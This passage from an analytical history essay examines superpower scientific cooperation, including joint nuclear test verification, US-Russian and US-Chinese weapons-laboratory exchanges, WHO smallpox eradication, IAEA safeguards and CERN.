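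The initial agreement covered one year, after which the two sides would decide whether to continue. American scientists would stay at the Soviet site in rotating teams of two, and Soviet scientists would go to three stations around the Nevada site, according to the press report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. In June 1987 a new agreement moved the three Soviet stations and provided for two more from 1988.

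At first there were no Soviet nuclear explosions to record, because Moscow had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* reported that the researchers were pleased with their data anyway. They could use earthquakes and background noise to learn how well seismic waves travelled through the region, but not how strong a signal an explosion of known size would produce there.

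In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists therefore jointly set off three chemical explosions in Kazakhstan. They knew the size of each charge, so they could compare it with the seismic signal. Khalturin and colleagues list two explosions of nine tons, with magnitudes of about 3.1, and one of 20 tons, with a magnitude of 2.7. The largest charge gave the weakest signal because it blew out of the ground. How a charge is buried can therefore affect the signal as much as its size does. The following April, scientists set off ten tons of TNT beneath a Nevada desert, according to the Black Rock Desert wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment*.

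The US government had missed an earlier chance to collect such data. During test ban talks in 1979, it proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, a Russian city. The Soviets accepted a few months later, but after they invaded Afghanistan, Washington decided that its export controls barred it from supplying the equipment. In July 1987, members of Congress proposed that a government agency install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, even as its officials complained that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet explosions.

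*Советско-американский проект*, a Russian article by Amramina and Pilipenko, credits the NRDC project with restarting official talks and showing that the accusations against Moscow were mistaken. This is probably too generous, because the Reagan administration repeated the accusations in 1988 and preferred a different measurement method in the talks. The project did prove that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments close to a nuclear test site. A group of American universities recognised this and in 1988 negotiated a larger programme with the Soviet Academy, with about 20 stations planned in the Soviet Union and a similar number in the United States.

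### The Joint Verification Experiment, step by step

Reagan wanted to renegotiate the 1974 treaty around CORRTEX, a method that measures an explosion from close range. Crews drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. A recorder on the surface measures the cable's length at intervals of thousandths of a second, which shows how fast the shock wave is spreading. A larger explosion drives a faster wave, so analysts can estimate the yield if they know the properties of the rock.

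The administration expected CORRTEX to measure yields at Soviet sites to within a factor of 1.3, compared with the factor of two it quoted for seismic methods. The 1.3 figure came from four trials in Nevada and applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in kinds of rock the Americans already knew. Near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the device could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

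Analysts also had to know which part of the recording to use. Van der Vink and Paine give the example of a 62-kiloton American test in granite. Data from a 4.5-millisecond period gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons, while data from a 3.7-millisecond period gave 60. Analysts would know to choose the shorter period only if they had experience with similar tests, so CORRTEX needed local calibration too.

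In June 1988 the two governments exchanged the data that the original protocol required. The Soviet side supplied the yields of five past tests. American experts could now compare these figures with seismic recordings of the explosions, but they still had to trust the figures. The Joint Verification Experiment let them measure an explosion themselves.

The first explosion took place in Nevada in August 1988, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. The Americans had put one CORRTEX cable in the hole with the device and another in the hole beside it. The Washington Post reported that the two cables gave yields of about 155 and 163 kilotons, so the method the United States preferred seemed to show that it had broken the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS was delighted, and reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured a legal yield of 140 kilotons. American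 officials insisted that the true yield was below the limit. They were probably right, because a method with an error of 30 percent will sometimes give readings above 150 kilotons for a legal test. Measurement error could also explain the Soviet tests that American officials had been calling likely violations.

The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and this time American scientists measured a Soviet test on site. Seismologists also used the test to check their own methods. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined measurements of two kinds of seismic wave and estimated a yield of 113 kilotons. Their formulas predated the experiment, so they were not fitted to its result.

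Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, estimated the yield at 118 kilotons using four stations within 750 kilometres. Applying a Nevada formula did not inflate their result, probably because the wave they used travels mainly through the Earth's crust and avoids the hot mantle. The two estimates differ by less than 5 percent, although the teams used different stations and waves.

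After this joint calibration, the two sides could start from a known result when they disagreed about another test. But one explosion could calibrate only one place, and it could not show that the same formula would work elsewhere, such as at the Soviet test site in the Arctic.

### What stayed hidden

CORRTEX measured the shock wave outside the canister that held the device, so neither country had to explain how its weapon worked. But visitors needed to know where the device sat in the canister and what surrounded it, because both affected the result. The physicist F. K. Lamb notes that such methods are more intrusive than seismic ones.

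The two governments shared more with each other than with the public. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet side was willing to publish the yields of the joint test and the five earlier ones, but the United States refused. NRDC and a lawyers' group sued for the data. The Department of Energy replied that the evidence of Soviet consent was only hearsay, and that what it knew of the Soviet position was also confidential. The case ended after the Soviet Union dissolved, without the data being released. Independent scientists therefore could not use the official yields to check the government's claims.

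They gained another source in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier explosions at Semipalatinsk. A seismic station in Norway had recorded waves that travelled through the crust from four of these explosions, and the yields estimated from them agreed with the published ones to within 30 percent. This was as accurate as CORRTEX was supposed to be, although the station was thousands of kilometres away. Ringdal (1989) also concluded from the Soviet figures that the Norwegian recordings could give very accurate yield estimates. The sample was small and the Soviets had reported the yields themselves, but the comparison did not support the claim that seismic methods were hopelessly inaccurate.

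### The protocol of 1990

Negotiators used the experience to write a new verification protocol for the 1974 treaty. Under the protocol, each country let the other take measurements at its test sites, which neither had allowed when they signed the treaty. The US Senate consented to ratification unanimously on 25 September 1990, after twice failing to complete the process in the previous 14 years. Earlier that year, the Bush administration had dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

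American teams had little opportunity to use the protocol in the Soviet Union. The last test at Semipalatinsk was in October 1989, and the last Soviet test anywhere was on 24 October 1990, a month after the Senate vote. The experiment was therefore far more useful for getting the treaty ratified than for checking compliance with it.

### Was measurement ever the real obstacle?

Van der Vink and Paine think the technical dispute was largely an excuse. In their view, the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to continue testing and exaggerated the difficulty of verification to delay a complete ban. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it works only when the host announces a test in advance and lets visitors install a cable, so it could not help enforce a complete ban, which requires detecting secret tests. Years of work on CORRTEX drew attention away from the seismic stations that such a ban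 would need.

The strongest evidence for this comes from opponents of a ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues because the more time negotiators spent on it, the easier it would be to hold off demands for a complete ban. White House officials privately told Scientific American much the same.

The technical record also fits this account. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for Congress, concluded that CORRTEX would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods (quoted in van der Vink and Paine). Administration witnesses called the study flawed but produced no evidence when a congressional committee asked for it.

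Paine was hardly neutral, since he worked for NRDC, which had campaigned for a test ban and sued for the data. The argument is also less convincing for the 1950s. The experts of 1958 had data from only one explosion, and American scientists who supported a test ban shared its opponents' doubts. Soviet motives in the 1980s were also mixed. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow went along with CORRTEX because it did not want to offend Washington while the two sides were negotiating larger arms agreements. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that Soviet weapons scientists may also have welcomed a way to postpone a complete ban.

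By the 1980s politics was probably the main obstacle, but measurement still mattered. As long as American scientists had not measured Soviet yields themselves, officials could present uncertainty as evidence of cheating, and outside critics could not decisively refute them. Joint measurement made that harder, but it did not persuade the White House to stop testing. Congress forced a pause in 1992 over the objections of the administration, which had already accepted the new protocol. When governments finally negotiated a complete ban, the Group of Scientific Experts was already running a trial version of the network they needed.

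## What happened when weapons laboratories worked together?

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests, and some of them came from the laboratories that designed the weapons. Over the next decade these laboratories took on longer joint projects, mainly to protect nuclear material from theft. Nearly all of this work came after the Cold War, when Russia was poor and the United States paid for much of it. American and Chinese weapons laboratories also worked together for about five years in the 1990s, but no American money went to China.

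There is only weak evidence that the United States shared permissive action link (PAL) technology with the Soviet Union, though people often cite this as an example of Cold War cooperation. A PAL is a lock that stops unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

### Did the United States share its nuclear locks?

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. The first PALs were little more than combination locks, while later ones shut down after several wrong attempts. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered PALs for all US nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands. Allied armies partly controlled some of these weapons, and the United States wanted to ensure that nobody could fire one without its permission. American commanders disliked the locks because one that failed in wartime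 would make the weapon useless.

The Cuban missile crisis gave Soviet leaders a similar worry four months later. According to *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995), only rules and the chain of command prevented Soviet officers in Cuba from using their nuclear weapons. On 26 October 1962 their commander, General Issa Pliev, apparently told Moscow that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles. He also asked for authority to prepare short-range missiles for launch if American troops invaded. Moscow refused to allow either step. Pliev obeyed, but if he and enough of his men had disobeyed, no lock would have stopped them from using the weapons.

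An unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans, and the US government might have assumed that Moscow had ordered it. A lock on a Soviet weapon therefore protected Americans too. But a country that trusts its locks may keep its weapons readier to fire. American officials later gave this as a reason not to share the locks, known as permissive action links (PALs), with Pakistan, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025).

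RAND also repeats the common claim that the United States "shared technology" on permissive action links (PALs) with the Soviet Union, citing it as a precedent for AI. A more specific account, also common, is that Washington offered the technology in 1971 and the Soviets then built something similar.

The dates do not fit this account well. Kramer finds that the Soviet Union began putting electronic locks into its long-range missiles in the second half of the 1960s, before the supposed offer. Shorter-range weapons had them by the early to mid-1970s, which would fit, but Kramer traces the Soviet interest in locks to Cuba and does not mention American help. Kramer worked mostly from Eastern European archives and warned that the most important documents were still in Moscow, so American ideas may have reached Soviet engineers in ways these archives do not show.

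At the strategic arms talks in April 1970, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, remarked that missile silos might be empty by the time an attack reached them, because the missiles would already be in flight. The American delegation drafted a reply about the danger of launching missiles on a warning that might be false. Washington had the draft changed to "avoid any implication of possible establishment of joint systems" against accidental or unauthorised launch, according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973).

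In these talks, the American delegation explained how the United States thought about accidental war but was careful not to offer shared equipment. The delegation suspected that the Soviets thought the United States planned to launch on warning, so its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, quoted the defence secretary, who had called this "a very dangerous strategy". Smith said he would welcome a similar Soviet statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification, and another Soviet delegate later said that his side considered the question closed.

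The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war in September 1971. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains the concern that a malfunction, a human mistake or a misread incident could start a war despite elaborate precautions. Each country promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards "as it deems necessary", which left the technology to each side. Private technical conversations may have gone further, but the public evidence for a shared aim is much stronger than the evidence for shared technology.

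The United States did not simply give its designs for weapon locks (PALs) even to allies. In the early 1970s, French scientists described their work to American scientists, who told them when they were on the wrong track, a practice the Americans called "negative guidance". When China asked for help with locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it thought the answer would reveal too much about American weapons. Advanced locks sit deep inside the weapon, so it is hard to explain how to fit one without explaining the weapon too. RAND instead attributes the failure with China to too little earlier contact between the two countries' experts, which is compatible with the first explanation.

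### Guarding nuclear material in Russia

After the Soviet Union dissolved, Western governments worried that thieves would sell Russian warheads or nuclear material on the black market. *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* (2002) describes two American programmes that tried to prevent this. One helped Russia secure warheads and the material from dismantled weapons. The other improved "material protection, control and accounting" at Russian civilian and military sites.

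Protection means the guards, fences and alarms that keep intruders out. Control means limiting which employees can reach the material and recording when they do. Accounting means regularly measuring how much material a site holds. Accounting matters because an employee who takes a few grams at a time may never set off an alarm, and without reliable accounts the site's staff cannot tell that anything is missing.

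The weapons laboratories were well placed to help because their directors had already visited each other's sites in February 1992, soon after the Soviet Union dissolved. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, later edited a history of the cooperation, *Doomed to Cooperate*. The work reached some of the most sensitive places in Russia, including the Siberian Chemical Combine, which had produced material for Soviet bombs. *US/Russian Cooperative Efforts in Nuclear Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* (Goloskokov, Yarygin and colleagues, 1998) describes the joint work there. Russian and American specialists wrote the paper together and presented it at a conference in Florida in July 1998.

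A separate exchange, from 1994 to 2005, dealt with the safety and security of warheads. The scientists mostly discussed procedures and general techniques, and left out weapon designs. This kind of help was easier to give than help with permissive action links (PALs), since a storeroom alarm, for example, reveals little about a bomb's internal design.

### Paying weapons scientists

The Soviet collapse also left many weapons scientists without a reliable income, and foreign governments feared that some would sell their skills abroad. In 1992 the European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. Norway, South Korea and Canada later joined as funders, according to the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*. The centre approved, financed and monitored civilian projects for former weapons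 scientists. The Russian parliament had not ratified the agreement, so the centre began work in 1994 under a provisional arrangement, according to *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation.

Russian laboratories badly needed the money. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) gives figures for the Ioffe Institute, a leading physics institute in St Petersburg.

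| Ioffe Institute | 1991 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of income** | | |
| Academy of Sciences | 33% | 60% |
| Industrial contracts | 33% | None listed |
| Government grants and programmes | 33% | 10% |
| International programmes, such as the ISTC | None listed | 30% |
| **Share of spending** | | |
| Salaries | 25% | 65% |
| Research and equipment | 40–50% | 5–7% |
| Utilities and other infrastructure | 2–3% | 25% |
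| Scientific materials | 22–33% | 3–5% |

In four years the institute had lost its industrial customers, and foreign programmes had taken over much of their share. It spent nearly all its money on wages and upkeep. According to the National Research Council, extra money covered salaries that were months overdue and rarely raised anyone's pay.

Over its life in Russia, the ISTC brought roughly $1 billion in foreign aid to research laboratories and gave civilian work to tens of thousands of weapons experts, according to The Moscow Times (2011). The US State Department's share was fairly small, at $221 million for 995 projects, 720 of them in Russia, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). All the funders together had spent $234 million on life-science projects involving about 10,000 experts. That is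 about $23,000 per expert over nearly two decades, including any spending on equipment.

Nobody knows how many scientists would have sold their skills without the money. Those who received grants still knew how to build weapons, and funding that kept a laboratory open may also have kept its weapons experts together. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who worked on nonproliferation, told reporters that the centre left a "mixed legacy" (Lincoln Daily News, 2011).

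By April 2011 officials were negotiating to close the Moscow headquarters. Russia's economy had grown quickly, and its government had come to see the centre as obsolete. Russia had launched a $700 billion programme to modernise its forces, so it could clearly afford to employ its weapons scientists. No political crisis forced Russia to leave. It had recently signed a new nuclear arms treaty with the United States and was letting military supplies for Afghanistan cross its territory.

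Donors can leave too. A similar centre in Ukraine was still operating in September 2025, when it trained medical staff in Azerbaijan with European money. On 7 January 2026, the Trump administration ordered the United States to withdraw from the centre and 65 other international organisations, according to *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

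The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) depended heavily on Russian weakness and foreign money, and Russia left once it no longer needed the aid. The joint work to secure nuclear material probably had a firmer basis, because Russia had its own reasons to stop theft. But it too began when Russia could not easily pay for better security. Neither programme shows whether weapons laboratories will cooperate when each side pays its own costs.

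### The US-China laboratory programme

The programme with China is a better test. In July 1994, Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Department of Energy to connect its weapons laboratories with their Chinese counterparts, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998). The American laboratories involved were Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, where Prindle managed the China projects. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. The China Institute of Atomic Energy (CIAE), a civilian body, also took part.

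The programme was unofficial, and officials did not join the exchanges, but both governments supervised it closely. A group from six US government agencies reviewed the work to make sure it fitted US policy. The Chinese scientists needed approval from the military commission that oversaw defence research. Each side contributed its own people and equipment. Prindle stresses that the budget was much smaller than the Russian programme's.

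The laboratories started with workshops in 1996 and 1997 to find topics that suited both sides. By mid-1998, they had got much further on some topics than on others.

| Topic | Chinese partner | Status in mid-1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting and accounting for nuclear material | CAEP and CIAE | Demonstration due in July |
| Modelling how material spreads in the atmosphere | A CAEP institute in Beijing | In progress |
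| Controlling nuclear exports | CAEP | One workshop held |
| Tracking nuclear material in transit | CAEP | Due to start in November |
| Analysing data from test ban monitoring | A CAEP institute in Beijing | Agreed in principle |
| Simulating on-site inspections | A CAEP institute in Beijing | Under discussion |
| Recording seismic signals from mines | CAEP and the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology | Both declined |

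The main project was the July 1998 demonstration at a CIAE laboratory just outside Beijing. The two sides planned to equip a vault-like room holding real nuclear material. China supplied the room, the material and instruments that could measure it without opening its containers. Some of these instruments count neutrons that arrive almost together, a sign of nuclear fission, to estimate how much material is present. The Americans supplied alarm sensors, a computer to control entry and display alarms, and software to keep accounts of the material. Scientists from CAEP, Los Alamos and Sandia had visited each other's laboratories to work out the specifications.

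The same equipment can guard any nuclear material, so neither side had to reveal a weapon. China was still cautious. A senior CAEP manager told the Americans in May 1998 that his academy had to limit its work in this field to protecting China's own material.

The atmospheric project was about test ban verification. A nuclear test can release radioactive particles that drift far from the site, and scientists can use weather data to trace them back to the source. The two sides planned to spend two years comparing their methods on sample problems, using data from the Chinese weather service.

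At the export control workshop in August 1997, American scientists explained how they help their government decide which technologies to restrict. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from CAEP's headquarters in the south-west to attend the workshop in Beijing. China issued new nuclear export rules the same week, so the workshop is very unlikely to have shaped them, but it may have affected who helped to apply them. A CAEP representative concluded that "the government has to listen to us" because CAEP's scientists knew which technologies were critical. The Americans had also hoped to reach the civilian nuclear institutes, but these did not attend.

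China's cooperation had limits. It rejected a 1996 American proposal to jointly analyse seismic signals from mines in both countries, which was meant to help test ban monitors recognise ordinary blasting. CAEP said the work was outside its scope. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, feared that the data might help others work out the yields of past explosions. The fear was reasonable, because the data would have helped foreign seismologists calibrate their recordings of Chinese tests. Soviet officials had disclosed some yields in 1988 because a treaty they wanted depended on it, but China had no such reason to disclose anything.

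Both countries learned from the work. Chinese scientists gained experience with new equipment and with the technical side of arms control, a field they had worked in for only about a decade. The Americans gained what Prindle calls "important and unique understanding" of China's nuclear complex, including a study of its key facilities. The US embassy described the export workshop as its "only inroad" into the military side of that complex. Prindle counts this as a success, but a Chinese security official might have seen it as a reason to end the programme.

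American plans were still expanding that autumn, although Congress was already investigating the laboratories. *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises* (Filarowski, 1998), presented at a conference in Shanghai, discussed exercises in which the two countries would practise inspecting a suspected nuclear test.

### The Cox report

In June 1998, a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox had begun investigating whether China had acquired sensitive technology when Chinese rockets launched American satellites. In October it extended its inquiry to suspected espionage at the weapons laboratories, according to Stanford's introduction to *The Cox Committee Report*, a later critique. The declassified version of the committee's own report, released on 25 May 1999, alleged that China had stolen secret information on all the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. The report's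 first volume also examined the laboratories' contacts with CAEP, according to Di Capua's *The Cox Report and the US* (1999).

The committee wanted the president to update congressional leaders at least every six months on what agencies were doing about Chinese espionage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons-Related Recommendations of the Cox Committee* (1999). The laboratory programme ended that year. The Cox report may not have been the only cause, because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade less than three weeks before the report came out, and relations were already very bad.

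In *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique Stanford University published in December 1999, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues disputed the committee's account of Chinese politics, its allegations of nuclear theft and its treatment of the laboratory exchange. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky objected that the committee had alleged extensive losses without weighing them against what the United States gained from scientific contact.

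These critics had a stake in the matter. Panofsky had led the American side of the private arms control talks with China, and Di Capua, who wrote the chapter on the exchange, worked at Livermore. But the American Institute of Physics (1999) also reported that the committee and the press tended to exaggerate China's nuclear capability.

The espionage charges are also weak evidence against the exchange itself. One alleged theft, of neutron bomb design data from Livermore, dated from the late 1970s, long before the programme began. China could have stolen all the secrets on the committee's list without learning anything from a workshop on alarms. The exchange brought together weapons designers from both countries, and either side's intelligence service could have tried to exploit that. Security officials therefore had reason to be cautious about the programme, but justifying an end to it required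 evidence about the exchange itself.

The programme did not survive a crisis. It depended on government laboratories and government approval, so an accusation against the laboratories was enough to stop it. Panofsky's privately funded talks eventually resumed.

### A return to civilian partners

Technical cooperation resumed on the civilian side. In 2005 the two countries held a week-long demonstration in Beijing, again at CIAE. It included joint work on a storage facility and workshops on measuring nuclear material and finding security weaknesses. The project cost $6 million, according to TerraDaily's *US Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005). The two countries' militaries had no nuclear relationship at the time.

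Linton Brooks, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, told reporters that, as far as he knew, this was the first demonstration of its kind in China. But the weapons laboratories had prepared a very similar one at the same institute seven years earlier. Brooks may have meant that the new one was broader, or the American government may have partly forgotten the earlier work.

In 2016, China and the United States opened a permanent centre outside Beijing for official cooperation on nuclear security. China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center runs it. Rivalry between the two countries has since "derailed official engagement", according to NTI (2026). Experts still meet there unofficially, which is a more modest use of the centre. On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held a track-two dialogue there on new types of reactor, attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities and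 the use of AI to detect intruders. Thorpe, writing for NTI, regards the talks as proof that experts from the two countries can still find plenty to agree on.

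## Did it help to put an international organisation in charge?

Only the two governments backed the programme between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories, and it ended when one of them turned against it. Some Cold War projects also involved an international organisation. This clearly helped in the campaign against smallpox, because the United States and the Soviet Union could both support the World Health Organization (WHO) without joining the other's programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a weaker precedent, since its inspectors mainly checked countries other than the two superpowers. In particle physics the two blocs kept separate laboratories and cooperated by agreement.

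### Soviet vaccine and American money

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the WHO's annual assembly to eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated endemic smallpox by 1936, but travellers from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Zhdanov promised 25 million doses of vaccine annually. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* says the United States was unenthusiastic because it was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria in which the Soviets had no part. The assembly adopted the smallpox goal in 1959 but gave it almost no money. For several years the programme had five staff and at most $200,000 a year.

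The United States changed its position on smallpox eradication in 1965, when President Johnson announced that it was ready to help end the disease by 1975. The malaria campaign was failing as mosquitoes became resistant to insecticide, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries.

The WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, expected a second failure. He asked for an American to run the programme so that the United States would share the blame, according to Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who got the job (*Smallpox*, Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2008). The US government paid Henderson's salary for the eleven years it lent him to the WHO. Soviet officials at first objected to an American running the programme because it had been their idea, but the head of their delegation later told Henderson that they had checked him out and would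 give him full support.

The two countries' contributions were very different.

| Contribution | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine given directly to countries, 1958–79 | about 1,400 million doses | about 190 million doses |
| Vaccine given through the WHO, 1967–84 | about 298 million doses | 2.4 million doses |
| Recorded value of all contributions, 1967–79 | $8.8 million | $25.0 million |

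The dollar values understate the Soviet contribution. Donors valued most vaccine at $10 to $16 per thousand doses, although it cost industrialised countries about $30 to $40 to make, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the WHO's official history. At that cost, the Soviet vaccine in the table would have been worth roughly $50 million to $70 million, though some of it dates from before 1967.

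The WHO also had less control than its reputation suggests. More than four-fifths of the Soviet vaccine went straight to the governments that used it, and about 70 percent of the American contribution bypassed the WHO's accounts too. The WHO's regular budget supplied about a third of the $98 million in international spending between 1967 and 1979. This money was useful because it could fill gaps that other donors left. In western and central Africa, for example, national governments paid salaries and the United States paid for nearly everything else, but the WHO covered petrol and vehicle repairs.

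The affected countries did most of the work. They spent about $200 million of their own money, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the official history. They also supplied most of the programme's roughly 150,000 field workers. By 1971 laboratories in the affected regions were making about 250 million doses of vaccine a year.

### Why the two sides needed little joint laboratory work

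Smallpox was unusually easy to fight with existing knowledge. One dose of the existing vaccine protected people for years, the virus had no animal host, and the rash was so distinctive that villagers could recognise it. American and Soviet scientists did not have to invent anything together before the campaign could start.

American and Soviet scientists mostly worked in parallel on smallpox eradication. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the advanced analysis of samples from the field. The WHO set a common standard for vaccine and had its reference laboratories test whether each batch met it. A Dutch institute tested the batches that countries offered to the WHO. A Soviet factory could therefore supply vaccine that everyone trusted without letting American scientists inside. The heat-resistance test first took four weeks at 37°C. In 1969 researchers showed that one hour at 100°C was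 equally reliable, which shortened the wait for every shipment.

When Soviet vaccine had quality problems, Henderson raised them privately and told colleagues that such issues should "not be openly discussed", to avoid straining the relationship. He later recalled only one real failure in the collaboration, when a Soviet co-author of the programme's final report would not allow a quotation from the dissident writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela finds in the archives that the relationship was more fragile than Henderson recalled, and suspects that he was too keen to present the programme as a Cold War success.

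The most important discoveries came from fieldwork. In eastern Nigeria in December 1966, a team short of vaccine and transport decided to vaccinate only around known outbreaks. By the following June the outbreaks had almost stopped, although the team had vaccinated only about 750,000 of the 12 million people there. The programme adopted this method, called surveillance and containment, in other countries. Staff searched for cases and vaccinated the people nearby, which was much quicker than vaccinating everyone.

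Working separately also meant that each side saw little of what the other was doing with the virus. The Soviet Union secretly developed smallpox as a biological weapon while it was helping to eradicate the disease, so its cooperation on a vaccine was no evidence that it was limiting its weapons research. Sandakhchiev, in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, recalls "a high degree of mutual suspicion" about weapons research during the collaboration. Eradication may have made the virus a more attractive weapon, since countries stopped vaccinating their populations once the disease had gone.

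### How Moscow came to support nuclear inspection

The IAEA has promoted peaceful nuclear technology since 1957 while trying to stop countries from using it to make weapons. In checks called safeguards, its inspectors compare a country's records of its nuclear material with what they find and measure in its plants.

The Soviet Union opposed safeguards at first, and the agency's board argued for a long time before approving its first inspection agreement, for a small Japanese reactor, in January 1959. According to *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007), Moscow likened the system to a "spider's web" that would trap developing countries and hold back their science. Fischer was a South African diplomat who helped draft the agency's statute and later worked for the agency for 25 years. India also distrusted the inspectors, while some West European governments wanted to protect Euratom, their own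 regional nuclear organisation.

The rules the board approved in 1961 were correspondingly weak. They covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of a routine inspection, and the host government chose the inspector's route and could send officials along. The government could also reject any inspector, and the agency was expected to ask informally first to avoid the embarrassment of a formal refusal (IAEA Bulletin (1997)).

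In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly gave safeguards its full support. Fischer thinks the main reason was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. China had also become Moscow's harshest critic after receiving Soviet help with its bomb, which showed the danger of sharing nuclear technology without controls. Relations with Washington had improved since the Cuban missile crisis, too. With Soviet support, the board soon extended safeguards to larger reactors, and by 1968 they covered almost every kind of nuclear plant.

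This agreement was easier to reach because inspections would mainly take place in other countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. It required no inspections in countries that already had the bomb. West Germany and Japan complained that inspectors might steal industrial secrets while their American, British and French competitors escaped inspection. They and other industrial countries won limits on how often inspectors could come and which parts of a plant they could routinely enter. The agency then took six years to negotiate its agreement with Euratom and bring it into force.

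The nuclear powers eventually accepted some inspection, through a clause that Fischer and other diplomats had once mocked. In 1956 the United States persuaded Thailand to propose that any country could invite inspectors to its own plants. Most delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government asking for inspection. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, now accept inspection voluntarily. But for 2024 the IAEA could report only on nuclear material in "selected facilities" in these countries. NEI Magazine notes that their agreements also allow them to withdraw material from inspection.

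The IAEA's record is weak evidence that rivals will let an international body inspect their own most sensitive work. It is better evidence that they can jointly support an inspectorate aimed at third parties whose weapons both fear. American and Soviet teams measured each other's nuclear tests under arrangements between their two governments. The seismic network for the later test ban has stations in both countries, but it detects explosions and does not inspect weapons laboratories.

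The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections had a serious gap. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a large secret nuclear weapons programme, which came to light only in 1991. Inspectors had been checking the plants that Iraq declared. The agency's staff had speculated about secret plants in the 1960s, but they expected national intelligence services to find them. After Iraq, the agency's members agreed on a protocol that gave inspectors more information and wider access, but each country still had to accept it separately.

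### CERN and Dubna

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was a West European project, though people sometimes describe it as a Cold War institution shared by East and West. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, all in Western Europe except Yugoslavia, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was a member. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

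In 1956 the Soviet Union and ten other communist countries, including China, set up their own laboratory, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. The two laboratories began exchanging scientists within a few years, but neither had any say in how the other was run.

A larger exchange began in 1967, when CERN signed an agreement with the Soviet government about a new accelerator at Serpukhov, south of Moscow. The machine was about to become the most powerful in the world. CERN supplied equipment for extracting and sorting the accelerator's particle beams, and in return West European physicists could join experiments there. Each side had something the other wanted, so they did not need a common budget or director.

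The rivals could also work together at CERN without being members. In the tense early 1980s, American, Soviet and Chinese physicists joined the same team to plan L3, a large experiment for CERN's next accelerator. Particle physics had little direct military use by then, and a detector divides easily into parts that different countries can build at home.

This openness depended on CERN's member governments. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status. In December 2023 the council decided to let CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire the following year. The Russian agreement ended on 30 November 2024, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to CERN's experiments.

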